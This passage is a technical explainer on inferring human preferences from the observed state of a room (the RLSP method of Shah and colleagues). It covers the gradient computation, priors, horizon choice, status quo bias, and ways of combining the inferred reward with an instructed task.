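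Several pasts may fit the observed state and imply different changes to the reward, so RLSP averages over them, weighting each by its probability. Suppose Alice crosses four squares of carpet in one past and none in another, and the first is three times as probable. The average is then three squares. If Alice would cross two on average under the current reward when free to end up anywhere, the gradient for carpet is three minus two, or +1. The new weight makes carpeted pasts more probable, so RLSP has to recompute Alice's policy and the probabilities of the pasts before the next update. It can stop when the two averages agree for every feature.

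Random outcomes complicate the estimate. If Alice squeezes past the vase at a 10% risk of breaking it and it survives, she was partly lucky. She did not know the outcome when she chose the action, so the observer should judge her choice by its average result. With many demonstrations, good and bad luck balance out, and the usual approximate gradient can ignore them. Luck does not balance out when there is only one observed state, because an observer who finds the vase intact considers only pasts in which it survived. Shah and colleagues therefore derive an exact gradient, which replaces the features that followed each action with the features that the action leads to on average.

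### Computing it without listing the pasts

With four actions per step and $T = 20$, Alice could have made about a trillion different sequences of choices. Many of them pass through the same states at the same times, so dynamic programming does the computation for each state and time only once.

RLSP first works backwards from $s_0$'s time step to the start. It computes the values that determine $\pi_t$, and then $F_t(s)$, the total features that Alice can expect to accumulate from state $s$ at time $t$ until the robot arrives. From these it obtains

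$$g_t(s,a) = f(s) + \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, F_{t+1}(s') - F_t(s)$$

This is the gradient of $\ln \pi_t(a \mid s)$. It is the difference between what Alice can expect after taking action $a$ and what she could expect before choosing. If the shortcut leads to more broken-vase steps than her average choice does, $g$ is positive for the broken-vase feature, because a higher reward for broken vases would make the shortcut more likely.

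RLSP then works forwards from the start, keeping two numbers up to date for each state. One is $p_t(s)$, the probability that Alice is in state $s$ at time $t$. The other is $G_t(s)$, the gradient of that probability, with one component for each feature:

$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} p_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$$

$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,G_t(s) + p_t(s)\,g_t(s,a)\,\big]$$

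A change in the weights can affect the chance of reaching $s'$ by changing the chance that Alice was in $s$ beforehand or by changing what she did there. The two terms in the last bracket account for these two effects. $G$ is zero at the start because the reward doesn't affect where Alice began. After $T$ steps, the gradient RLSP needs is $G_0(s_0)/p_0(s_0)$.

For a world with 100 states, each pass covers 8,000 combinations of state, action and time instead of a trillion sequences. The computation stays small only if the world has few states. Adding ten vases that can each be whole or broken multiplies the number of states by 1,024, which is one reason Shah and colleagues tested RLSP only in small gridworlds.

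### A reward that explains everything

The likelihood alone does not favour sensible explanations. Suppose a reward is positive in the state the robot observes, $s_0$, and zero in every other. There are 100 states, and Alice can move from any of them to any other in one step. If she is indifferent, she ends in $s_0$ 1% of the time. A reward of 1 on $s_0$ raises this to about 2.7%, and a reward of 10 raises it to 99.6%. Larger rewards bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, the highest likelihood any explanation can have.

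The same trick would work for any room. If the robot found a broken vase and chairs facing the wall, it could conclude that Alice wanted exactly that. The reward is also of little use once something changes, because it gives a room with one chair slightly out of place the same score as a room on fire. Lindner and colleagues expect this kind of result if a neural network has to learn the relevant features from the RLSP gradient, since one state contains too little information to identify them.

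RLSP avoids the problem because a person chooses the features. In the room with the vase, Shah and colleagues use the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at each of the doors. Two rooms that differ only in the position of a sock have the same features, and therefore the same reward, whatever the weights. The robot cannot conclude that Alice wanted the sock where it is, or learn that she hates socks on the floor, even if she has kept the room tidy for years. The list of features therefore already specifies much of what Alice cares about, and $s_0$ helps determine the signs and sizes of the weights.

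A reward that is linear in the features can be applied to rooms nobody has seen. After learning a weight from one intact vase, the robot will treat two broken vases as exactly twice as bad as one. This is reasonable for unrelated vases, but it would be wrong for a matching pair that Alice values only as a pair. The observed room contains no evidence about which case applies.

The Gaussian prior makes large weights less probable than small ones. In the two-state room, the likelihood keeps rising as the penalty for a broken vase grows, so it has no maximum. A prior centred on zero makes the best estimate finite. With $T = 10$, the estimated penalty is 1.16 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and 1.62 if the standard deviation is 2. The observed state of the vase determines that there is a penalty, but the size of the penalty depends partly on the prior.

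The prior also determines how the robot chooses between rewards that fit the evidence equally well. In the earlier example of the lamp and its switch, the likelihood depends only on the sum of the two weights. A Gaussian prior with equal spread in every direction then favors equal weights, because ½ and ½ have a smaller sum of squares than 1 and 0. The robot therefore places equal value on light and raised switches, even if Alice cares only about light.

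Shah and colleagues also tried to estimate the range of plausible rewards instead of a single best one. Their sampler proposes a random change to the weights, solves for Alice's policy again, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new reward explains $s_0$. In early experiments this was slower and noisier than the gradient method, and they did not test it further. They note that the full range would show which weights remain uncertain, so the robot could be cautious about those features or ask Alice. With a single estimate, the robot cannot tell whether a weight is zero because the evidence supports that value or because there is no evidence about the feature.

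### The two vase rooms

This distinction matters in the two gridworlds that Shah and colleagues built around the vase. In both, the robot is again told to reach the purple door, and if it follows that instruction literally, it walks over the vase.

In the first room, Alice could easily have stepped on the vase but didn't, and the robot knows where she started. RLSP therefore infers a negative weight on broken vases. The robot maximises the sum of the inferred reward and the instructed one, so it goes around the vase. RLSP also infers a small positive weight on carpets, although Alice crossed carpet only because it lay on most routes to another door.

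In the second room, the vase is far from Alice's shortest route but lies directly on the robot's. The robot again knows that Alice started in the bottom left corner. This time RLSP gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot breaks the vase. As Shah and Krasheninnikov explain, Alice could only have broken it by taking a very long detour, and pasts with such detours contribute little to the likelihood. The robot would therefore expect to see an intact vase whether or not she cares about it.

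Two simpler methods protect the vase in both rooms. One penalises any change to the features of $s_0$. The other, called relative reachability, penalises actions that make other states unreachable. For example, breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. Neither method depends on where Alice walked, so the vase's position does not affect the result.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the robot's knowledge of where Alice started with a uniform prior over all states. Although it had less information, the robot did better in the second room and avoided the vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there to her goal would have gone over the vase, so the intact vase is now evidence that she steered around it. In the first room, the estimated penalty for a broken vase became smaller, and the weight on carpets changed from slightly positive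 to almost zero.

A rough calculation shows why not knowing the start weakens the evidence in the first room but slightly strengthens it in the second. Suppose a careful Alice always leaves the vase intact, while an indifferent Alice, when the start is known, leaves it intact 5% of the time in the first room and 99.9% of the time in the second. An intact vase then favours the careful Alice by a factor of 20 in the first room and 1.001 in the second. Now suppose the start is unknown, and in each room one start in five puts the vase on Alice's route. An indifferent Alice then leaves it intact about 80% of the time, so the factor is about 1.2 in both rooms.

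Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of pasts, which keeps RLSP from overfitting to the few that a known start allows. This is convincing for the carpets, where the robot had mistaken an accident of one route for a preference. The far-away vase is different because, if Alice really did start in the corner, the robot saved it by giving weight to walks she never took. The robot's conclusion was right because she does mind broken vases, but it would have been just as careful with a cardboard box that she was happy to see crushed, if crushing it were a feature.

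The uniform prior over starting states is easier to defend when the history is longer. Someone who has lived in a house for years has crossed its rooms many times from many starting points, so a single walk from a known corner is a poor model of their behavior. The prior over starting states can also supply information that $s_0$ does not contain. Lindner and colleagues give the example of seeing Alice leave San Francisco airport, where the flight an observer should infer depends on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo.

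### How long Alice has been acting

RLSP also needs a value for $T$, the number of steps Alice has spent acting on her preferences. A robot will rarely know this. To test the effect of a wrong value, Shah and colleagues varied the $T$ that RLSP assumed and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the robot then collected. They used a uniform prior over starting states, because with a known starting state RLSP often detected that Alice could not have reached $s_0$ in the assumed time.

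Performance fell when the assumed horizon was too short. One or two actions could have served many goals, so they provide little evidence about Alice's reward. In the two-state room, with a prior of standard deviation 1, the estimated penalty is 0.40 for $T = 1$ and 1.16 for $T = 10$.

When the horizon was too long, RLSP still correctly inferred what the robot should avoid, since a vase still intact after 100 steps is stronger evidence that Alice cares about not breaking it than one intact after 10. But RLSP became worse at inferring tasks. For instance, if Alice has picked only two apples in 100 steps, she does not seem to want apples very much.

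The inferred preference can even reverse depending on how long Alice has been acting. Suppose the robot finds three folded shirts on a bed beside a large heap of unfolded ones. At each step, Alice could have folded a shirt or done one of nine other things, and folded shirts are the only feature. An indifferent Alice folds one shirt every ten steps on average. If she has been at home for 10 steps, three shirts are more than the robot would expect from indifference, so it infers that she likes them folded. If she has been there for 30 steps, three is the number it would expect from indifference. After 100 steps, an indifferent Alice would have folded ten on average, so the robot infers that she prefers her shirts unfolded. An unbroken vase can't produce this reversal, because an indifferent Alice never becomes more likely to leave it unbroken as time passes.

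Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of $T$ matters but that performance degrades gracefully, at worst to what the robot would achieve by following its instructions alone. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) call RLSP highly sensitive to $T$ in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*. These descriptions are compatible because a robot with a sensible instruction lost nothing in these gridworlds, even though the reward inferred for Alice may change considerably with $T$.

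### Where the model of Alice can fail

Every probability in the sum depends on the robot's model of how the room works. If the vase is glued to a heavy stand and the robot believes it is loose, the robot will calculate that an indifferent Alice had a 0.1% chance of leaving it intact, when the true figure is 100%. It will then infer that Alice strongly prefers the vase intact, even though she could not have broken it. The robot cannot correct this mistake by examining $s_0$ more closely. Shah and colleagues point out that no one can learn the dynamics from a single state, so a robot that starts without them would have to learn them while acting and revise what it infers about Alice's preferences as its model improves.

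RLSP also assumes that Alice planned for exactly $T$ steps, ending when the robot arrived. This fixed horizon comes from maximum causal entropy IRL, where demonstrations normally do end, but Alice will keep living in the house after the robot arrives. In the two-state room with a penalty of 1 and $T = 10$, her probability of taking the shortcut under the model is 1% at the first step and 27% at the last, when she has only one more step of mess to face. If she expects to use the room for ten more steps after the robot arrives, the probability that the vase is still intact on its arrival rises from 43% to 97%. RLSP therefore needs a larger penalty to explain the intact vase than it would if it took her future into account.

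The mistake is more serious when $s_0$ is a stage in a longer plan. If the robot arrives the evening before a holiday and finds suitcases in the hall, RLSP will treat having them there as something Alice wants for its own sake. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people make long plans with several levels, and that a robot that sees only part of one may infer bad rewards.

Chandra and colleagues drop both assumptions. They sum over pasts of every length and allow the observer to see the agent partway to its goal. They weight each possible path by the inverse of its length, assuming that the observed state was equally likely to come from any point along the path. In one of their tests, a fire alarm interrupts a person spelling a word with letter blocks, and the observer has to guess the word from the unfinished stacks.

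This enlarges the sum, which they estimate by tracing paths backwards from the observed state, much as computer graphics programs trace light backwards from a camera. Most paths simulated forwards never pass through the observed state, and with the letter blocks, 1,000 forward simulations sometimes produced no match. On a grid of 7 by 7 squares, an earlier forward method needed more than 300,000 simulated paths per goal, while the backward method gave comparable results with 10. The backward method's conclusions also correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people who looked at the same scenes.

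In this work, however, each agent has only one goal state, and the observer chooses from a list of possible goals. The observer can therefore guess a person's task, such as which word they were spelling, but not whether they would mind a broken vase on the way to the table, because a reward with a single goal state cannot represent preferences about anything besides the goal.

RLSP also assumes that one person produced $s_0$. If Alice opens the window whenever she passes it and Bob closes it whenever he passes it, the robot may find it open or closed. A single reward that has to explain both people's actions will probably give little weight to windows, even though Alice and Bob both care a good deal about them. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a room as the work of several people with different goals, but RLSP has only one vector of weights.

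That vector also has to stay the same for all $T$ steps. Suppose Alice gave up drinking last month, but her wine cabinet is still full of bottles she collected over ten years. A robot that assumes a long history will infer that she wants a well-stocked cabinet, because for most of that time she did. This limits the benefit of a long horizon, since looking further back makes the robot's estimate depend more on what Alice used to want.

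Finally, a state may suit people without resulting from anything they did. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there. RLSP would not infer this preference, because the air meets it in spite of human action. They consider this a minor problem for household robots, but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

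## Why the inferred reward favours doing nothing

Suppose RLSP avoids all of these problems because the robot knows how the house works, Alice has been acting there alone, and the features are sensible. Without further instruction, the robot will maximise the reward it has inferred. Shah and colleagues expect it to stand still, because the inferred reward "is likely to incentivize no-ops, which is not very interesting". Most of their experiments therefore combine that reward with an instruction, such as to go to the purple door.

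Their remark rests on a short argument:

1. No state has a higher inferred reward than $s_0$.
2. The robot starts in $s_0$.
3. The no-op leaves $s_0$ unchanged.
4. Therefore, doing nothing is optimal.

By premise 1, the robot can't earn more than $r(s_0)$ on any step, so no policy earns more than $n\,r(s_0)$ over $n$ steps. By premises 2 and 3, a robot that always takes the no-op is in $s_0$ at every step and earns exactly $n\,r(s_0)$. With a discount, the sum of the discount weights replaces $n$ in both totals, and the proof still works.

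The argument doesn't show that doing nothing is the only optimal policy. If the inferred reward depends only on the number of broken vases, every state with an intact vase is as good as $s_0$, so the robot could pace around the vase without losing any reward. It has to do nothing only if $s_0$ is strictly better than every other state and no other action keeps the robot in $s_0$.

The conclusion can also be true when premise 1 is false. Suppose one of Alice's two vases is already broken and the robot can't mend it. A state with two intact vases would have a higher reward than $s_0$, but the robot can't reach it. Doing nothing is still optimal because $s_0$ is the best state the robot can reach.

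### Ending up in a state and wanting to be there

Shah and colleagues base premise 1 on the fact that RLSP searches for a reward that Alice could have been maximising when she ended up in $s_0$. That is a good reason to expect $s_0$ to have a high reward compared with the other states she could have reached. But Alice may have run out of time before reaching something better, or $s_0$ may have been a step towards something else.

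Take three positions in a line, A, B and C. At each step Alice can go left, stay or go right, and she bumps into a wall if she goes left at A or right at C. She starts at A, takes one step, and the robot sees her at B. If the reward is 0 at A and $\theta$ at B, the likelihood under RLSP's model is

$$p(\text{B} \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{e^{\theta} + 2}$$

because one action takes her to B and the other two leave her at A. The probability is 0.33 if she is indifferent ($\theta = 0$) and 0.79 if $\theta = 2$. The reward at C doesn't appear in the formula, since she could not have reached C in one step.

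The robot's next action depends on the reward at C, which depends on the features. Suppose each position has its own weight, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable weights are then −0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C. C's weight stays at the prior mean because the observation doesn't affect it. B has the highest reward, so the robot stays there.

Now suppose that the only feature is the distance from A, so the reward is $\theta$ at B and $2\theta$ at C. The likelihood is the same function of $\theta$ as before, so with the same prior the estimate is $\theta = 0.54$. This makes C worth 1.08, and the robot walks to C. Seeing Alice at B gives the robot no way to choose between these two rewards, so its choice depends on the list of features it was given.

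The robot would learn more if Alice had had longer. Suppose she took two steps from A and is still at B, having passed up a chance to reach C. Under the reward that rises with distance, she now has at most a 37% chance of being at B, whatever the value of $\theta$. Under a reward of 2 at B and nothing elsewhere, she still has a 79% chance. With separate weights, C's weight becomes negative, which supports premise 1. With the distance feature, the estimate of $\theta$ falls to 0.24 after two steps and below 0.01 after ten. But a robot with no other instruction still goes to C if the estimate is positive at all, because a maximiser acts on the sign of a weight even when the evidence for it is negligible.

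The distance feature has this effect only because the robot knows that Alice came from A. If she was equally likely to have started at A, B or C, she was as likely to have stepped from C as from A, and the estimate of $\theta$ is zero. The robot then has no reason to move. With separate weights, B still has the highest reward.

Lindner and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility for Deep RLSP, their version of the algorithm for larger environments. Without information about where the person started, Deep RLSP could infer that they were in $s_0$ from the beginning and did nothing. The simulated past would then match the behaviour that the learned policy predicts, so the gradient would be zero. Lindner and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments.

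### Moving boxes

Suppose the robot arrives the day before Alice moves house and finds her living room full of packed boxes. She may dislike living among boxes, but she packed them because she wants her things in her new home tomorrow. As with the holiday suitcases, RLSP assumes that her plan ended when the robot arrived, so it infers that she likes boxes.

The line of three positions shows how much this assumption matters. Let A be the old home before packing, B the same home full of boxes, and C the new home. Suppose that Alice's reward is 2 at C and 0 at A and B. If she stops when the robot arrives, this reward explains her presence at B no better than indifference does. If she still has one step to take, the probability of finding her at B is

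$$\frac{2 + e^{2}}{8 + e^{2}} = 0.61$$

because she has to be at B now to reach C in time. The table compares this explanation with the earlier ones.

| Reward at A, B and C | When Alice stops | Probability of finding her at B | What a robot at B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | when the robot arrives | 0.79 | stays |
| 0, 2, 4 | when the robot arrives | 0.79 | walks to C |
| 0, 0, 2 | when the robot arrives | 0.33 | walks to C |
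| 0, 0, 2 | one step later | 0.61 | walks to C |

Premise 1 is about the inferred reward, and here it may be true of that reward but false of Alice's own. If each stage of the move has its own weight, RLSP gives the boxed-up living room the highest reward. The no-op argument then holds, and the robot does nothing on moving day. An observer who allowed for Alice's future could instead infer that she wants to be in the new home. Premise 1 would then be false of the inferred reward too, and the robot would start loading the van.

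If the feature is the number of packed boxes, RLSP's mistake instead leads the robot to keep packing. This helps on the day before the move, but on the day after it, the robot would repack whatever Alice unpacked.

### Apple collection

A reward that is linear in a count is highest at one end of the count's range. The number of broken vases in Alice's room is zero and can't go lower, so a negative weight on broken vases makes $s_0$ as good as any state can be. A basket with two apples is in the middle of the range. No weight on apples makes two the best number, because a positive weight makes three better than two and a negative weight makes one better than two. Premise 1 is therefore more likely to hold for damage that Alice avoided than for things she was accumulating, at least when the features are counts.

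Shah and colleagues tested this kind of case in a gridworld with three trees that grow apples and a basket for collecting them. The basket was empty when Alice started and contains two apples in $s_0$. The features are the number of apples in baskets, the number on trees, whether the robot is carrying an apple, and each location the robot could occupy. The instructed reward is zero everywhere, so anything useful the robot does has to come from the inferred reward, which makes the experiment a good test of the no-op argument.

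RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in baskets, a negative weight on apples on trees, and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. The robot could have stayed in $s_0$, but it went on harvesting because the inferred reward was higher in states with more apples in the basket. As with the distance feature, the robot extended the change Alice had begun.

Two of the three weights look like by-products of filling the basket. Alice had to take apples off trees and carry them, so these features appear in the pasts that explain $s_0$, but she may have nothing against apples on trees. Shah and colleagues describe these weights as spurious. The weights did no harm in this gridworld, but a robot whose reward penalised apples on trees would keep picking them even if Alice had no use for the fruit.

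The robot also harvested well when it had only a uniform prior over Alice's starting state, although the weight on apples in baskets was smaller. Alice might have started with one or two apples in the basket, which would mean that she had picked fewer and cared less about them. RLSP ruled out starts with three or more as inconsistent with $s_0$, because the number of apples in the basket only goes up. This let the robot infer a direction, which it could not do on the line, where Alice could have come to B from either side.

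Lindner and colleagues repeated the experiment with Deep RLSP, using the same features, and their robot also continued to collect apples. They compared it with a shortcut called AverageFeatures, which weights each feature in proportion to its value in $s_0$ without simulating the past. The AverageFeatures robot put apples in the basket too, but it avoided the furthest tree because it also earned reward for staying in its original location. This reward combines both halves of the A, B, C example, since the apple count encourages the robot to keep collecting while the location feature encourages it to stay where it is.

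It is hard to tell whether either robot would please Alice, because she may want as many apples as possible or may have needed only two for a pie. Shah and colleagues doubt that learning tasks in this way is desirable, since the robot may carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice sets.

### Starting elsewhere, or being unable to stay

In the gridworlds, premise 2 is true by construction because the robot begins in the state that Alice left. Outside them, it is only approximately true, because the robot has a body that was not in the room when Alice finished. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the "human" and the "robot" were the same in their experiments but will not be in a realistic application.

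When the features include a location, it matters whether the reward concerns Alice's location or the robot's. Suppose Alice finished at the black door and RLSP inferred a reward for being there. If the designer applies that reward to the robot's position, a robot that starts in a cupboard will walk to the black door. If the reward concerns Alice's position, the robot might try to keep her at the door. The designer would have to decide which aspects of the state count as Alice's and which as the robot's, because $s_0$ doesn't determine this.

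Premise 2 may also fail because time passes between observing the state and acting on it. If the robot observes the room on Monday and somebody moves a chair before it starts work on Tuesday, it will put the chair back, provided that the features record the chair's position and moving it doesn't otherwise reduce the reward. On the line, a robot with a weight of 0.45 on B walks to B from either end.

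On premise 3, Shah and colleagues say only that a no-op is often available. The proof also requires the no-op to keep the state at $s_0$. It does so in a still room, but it won't keep a vase free of dust or a cheetah balanced on its front leg. If the robot on the line has to move at every step and can't bump into a wall, it can't stay at B. With the separate weights, its best option is then to move back and forth between B and C, earning 0.45 on every second step.

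The proof works with any action that leaves $s_0$ unchanged, not only a no-op, but it then shows that taking that action is optimal. At A, for instance, a robot can stay where it is by pushing left against the wall. If A is the best position, pushing against the wall forever is as good as standing still.

### Liking a state and liking inaction

Under any state-only reward, a robot like the one at the wall can prefer the no-op to another action only because of where the two actions lead. To make it prefer inaction for its own sake, a designer would have to reward the no-op itself, for example with a bonus of 1 each time, or add the robot's last action to the state.

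A robot rewarded for being in $s_0$ and a robot rewarded for inaction behave identically as long as all three premises hold. If we move both from B to A, the first walks back to B and the second stays at A. Similarly, if Alice takes a mug out of the cupboard, the robot rewarded for inaction leaves it alone, but the robot rewarded for $s_0$ may put it back as soon as she sets it down. A strong reward for the observed state can therefore make a robot intervene often around someone who keeps changing things.

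A state-only reward also limits what the robot can learn about Alice. Suppose she starts at A and is at A again ten steps later. An indifferent Alice would be there 34% of the time, so the robot has some evidence that she isn't indifferent. She may like A, or she may dislike walking, but RLSP can represent only the first explanation with this kind of reward. A robot that starts at C will then walk to A on her behalf, though it would have no reason to if it had learned that she dislikes walking.

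Researchers accept this limit because state-only rewards have an advantage in new environments. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) argues that preferences over states alone are less sensitive to the dynamics under which the expert acted, so they are more likely to help predict the best policy under different dynamics or learn new tasks. A household robot needs this kind of transfer because it may have wheels where Alice has legs. A penalty on her footsteps would have no obvious meaning for the robot, but a reward for keeping a vase unbroken would apply to both.

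### Status quo bias

Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, uses the term "status quo bias" for the tendency of a reward inferred from an observed state to favour keeping that state. Suppose Alice's desk is clear every Monday and covered in papers every Friday. A robot that arrives on Monday may infer that she wants a clear desk, while one that arrives on Friday may infer that she wants papers on it. Alice has the same preferences on both days, so it is fair to call this a bias. The inferred reward differs because the robot treats whatever it happens to find as something she was aiming at.

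Even so, a tendency to keep things as they are is useful in a house that someone has already arranged. Shah and Krasheninnikov argue that if people have optimised the world for their preferences, most ways of changing it will be bad, so doing nothing will often be one of the robot's better options. Suppose a room contains 20 objects, each of which could be in any of 10 places, and 18 are where Alice wants them. If the robot moves a random object to a random new place, it makes the room worse 90% of the time and better about 1% of the time. It could do much better if it knew which two objects were out of place, but it can't tell that from $s_0$.

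The bias also helps with preferences that people forget to mention. Shah's dissertation concludes that observing a final state is particularly well suited to inferring what a robot should not change. Lindner and colleagues give the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. A visitor knows to be careful without being told, because someone must have cared enough to build it. A robot that inferred a strong preference for the observed state would also be careful, even if its owner forgot to mention the cards.

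Wrongly doing nothing may also do relatively little harm. If a robot wrongly leaves a shelf undusted, Alice can dust it tomorrow, but if it wrongly concludes from two apples that she wants all of them, it may strip the trees before she notices. The status quo bias limits how much a robot will do on the basis of one observation, which is an advantage when that observation is also consistent with quite different rewards. However, this argument applies only when the robot keeps still, and the same bias can also lead it to act unhelpfully, as when it returns Alice's mug to the cupboard.

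The inferred reward is close to useless, though, as a robot's only objective. Shah and Krasheninnikov define chores as ways in which people want their house to be different from how it is now, so a robot that favours the present state has no reason to do them. They point out that if Alice's room is messy, the reward inferred from it will not encourage cleaning. The robot does less as the three premises hold more fully.

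When premise 1 fails, the robot may do something, as it did with the apples. But it can only continue changes that Alice has already begun, in directions that the features allow. It cannot infer a wish that has left no trace in the room. If she would like the walls painted blue but has never had time to paint them, the white walls are no evidence of that wish and may even be evidence against it.

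The case for the bias is strongest for things that Alice had many opportunities to change and that would have changed if she had been careless, such as a vase on a busy route, and weakest for things she has not got round to, such as tidying a mess. The inferred reward favours leaving both as they are, so a robot that only maximises it will protect the mess along with the vase. Shah's dissertation therefore concludes that a robot will usually need other information about people's preferences before it changes its environment.

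## Combining the inferred reward with a task

A chore changes the house, and the reward inferred from $s_0$ favours the house as it is. A robot that uses both therefore has to trade one against the other. Shah and colleagues do this by adding them:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ is the list of weights that RLSP infers from $s_0$, and $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is the list that someone specifies, such as one that rewards being at the purple door. The number $\lambda$ sets how much $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ counts.

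### Choosing λ

Suppose the robot starts at the black door, where Alice finished, and has 20 steps. It has inferred a reward of 0.5 for each step at the black door and −1 for each step with a broken vase. The instruction gives a reward of 1 for each step at the purple door. If the robot goes around the vase, it reaches the purple door on step 6 and spends 15 steps there. If it goes over the vase, it reaches the door on step 4 and spends 17 steps there, but it breaks the vase on step 2 and so spends 19 steps with a broken vase. The table shows the total reward for each plan.

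| λ | Stay at the black door | Go around the vase | Go over the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | −10.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 12 | 10 | 180 | 185 |

The robot behaves as Alice wants only for values between about 0.67 and 9.5. Below that range it never leaves the black door, and above it the robot breaks the vase to arrive two steps sooner.

There may be no such values of $\lambda$. If the evidence about the vase was weak and the inferred penalty is only 0.05, the robot stays put for any $\lambda$ below about 0.64 and walks over the vase for any $\lambda$ above it. Raising $\lambda$ makes both the black door and the vase matter less to the robot.

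The right value of $\lambda$ also changes with details unrelated to Alice's preferences. If the programmer awards 10 points at the purple door instead of 1, the usable range shrinks to between 0.067 and 0.95. If the detour takes ten extra steps instead of two, the range is 1.43 to 1.9, and a robot with $\lambda = 2$ breaks the vase.

Shah and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for RLSP and for the methods they compared it with. They had written the true reward for each gridworld, so they could measure how much of it a robot collected at each setting. In a real house, nobody has written down the true reward, and a designer who had it could give it to the robot instead of inferring one. A designer could try several settings and ask Alice which she prefers, but Alice would learn that a setting was too high only after the robot broke a vase.

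### Centring the prior on the instruction

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues try another way to combine the rewards. They centre RLSP's Gaussian prior on $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ instead of zero, and the robot maximises the reward RLSP returns.

The width of the prior now serves the same purpose as $\lambda$. A narrow prior keeps the final reward close to the instruction, including the instruction's weight of zero on broken vases. In the two-state vase room with $T = 10$, reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 lowers the estimated penalty for a broken vase from 1.16 to 0.09. With a wide prior, the evidence from $s_0$ can override the instruction and leave the robot standing still.

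Shah and colleagues point out that this seemingly principled Bayesian method uses the wrong prior. The prior implies that, before seeing the room, the robot should expect Alice's reward to resemble the reward her instruction specifies. But she probably gives the instruction because she wants to change a room she has already arranged to suit her, so the two rewards will differ in a predictable way. The designer can't drop the assumption, because without it the robot has no reason to follow the instruction.

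They compared the two methods in three gridworlds, varying the width of the prior in both and fixing $\lambda$ at 1 for the additive one. The two methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that adding the rewards was slightly more robust. Addition also works when the two rewards use different features.

### Separating Alice's errand from her standards

In the example with the two doors, the weight on the black door comes from an errand Alice has finished. The weight on broken vases comes from a condition she respected on the way, which still applies to the robot. Shah and colleagues propose splitting the inferred reward into $\theta_{\text{task}}$ for what Alice was doing and $\theta_{\text{frame}}$ for what she wanted to preserve. The robot would then maximise $\theta_{\text{frame}} + \lambda\theta_{\text{spec}}$. The name "frame" comes from the frame problem in AI, the difficulty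 of specifying everything that stays the same as well as what changes.

With the black door's weight removed, the robot earns no reward for staying there, so any positive $\lambda$ is enough to make it move. The upper limit is still 9.5, because the split does not affect how the robot weighs a vase against two steps at the purple door.

RLSP returns one list of weights without marking which belong to the errand, and a single state may not settle the question, as with the two apples in the basket. Shah and colleagues expect that modelling several people, or one person with several subgoals, would help to separate the errand's weights from the rest. If Alice was heading for the black door and Bob for the kitchen, and both walked around the vase, then avoiding the vase is what their behaviour has in common.

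Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested a similar split using demonstrations. They took each task's reward as known and learned a "common-sense" reward that all the tasks share. In their experiments, a simulated robot arm had to do tasks such as closing a drawer while moving at a target speed, and the common-sense reward was for moving at that speed.

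When Glazer and colleagues learned a reward from a single task, the agent trained alongside the reward moved at the right speed, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even on the same task with the same target. Rewards learned from one kind of task also transferred poorly to other kinds. New agents reached 82–93% of the target speed on the kind of task that the reward came from, but only 20–50% on others. Glazer and colleagues report that training on several kinds of task together solves the problem.

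This supports the idea that variety in the tasks separates the two parts. It is weaker evidence that a robot could separate them using $s_0$, because Glazer and colleagues had 60,000 trajectories from each expert in their single-task experiments and knew what every expert was trying to do. At home, knowledge of the task may be easier to supply than that many trajectories. If Alice tells the robot that she was on her way to the black door, the inferred reward only has to explain the rest of what she did.

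### Treating the instruction as evidence

All of these methods accept $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ as given. Jeon and colleagues instead treat it as further evidence about a reward that the robot never observes directly. Their framework, reward-rational choice, describes every piece of evidence as a person's choice from a set of options. To use a new kind of evidence, the designer has to specify the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for. A demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories. Switching a robot off is a choice to have it stay where it is rather than carry on, and $s_0$ is a choice among the states in which Alice could have left the room.

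If the choices are independent once the reward is given, the robot can multiply their probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r)$$

Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities: Alice wants the robot at the purple door and cares about the vase, she wants it there and doesn't care about the vase, or she cares about the vase and wants the robot to stay where it is. The vase is intact with probability 1 if she cares about it and 0.05 if she doesn't. She tells the robot to go to the door with probability 0.5 if she wants it there and 0.01 if she doesn't. The products for the three possibilities are 0.5, 0.025 and 0.01, so the first has a probability of 93%. The robot therefore goes to the door and avoids the vase, without anyone having to choose a $\lambda$.

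Each kind of evidence is still weighted, through its own reliability parameter $\beta$. But $\beta$ describes people's behaviour, so a designer could in principle estimate it from data.

This view also helps when an instruction leaves something out. Jeon and colleagues treat a specified reward as one kind of evidence, assuming that a designer picks it because it works well in the test environments. If those environments had no vases, a weight of zero on broken vases is no evidence that Alice doesn't mind them, but adding the specified reward to the inferred one would treat it as if it were.

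Instructions in words can also be evidence against doing nothing. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but Jeon and colleagues argue that it has misunderstood, because a person who wanted it to do nothing would have said so. A robot that considers what else Alice could have said would therefore have evidence against the status quo that $s_0$ can't provide.

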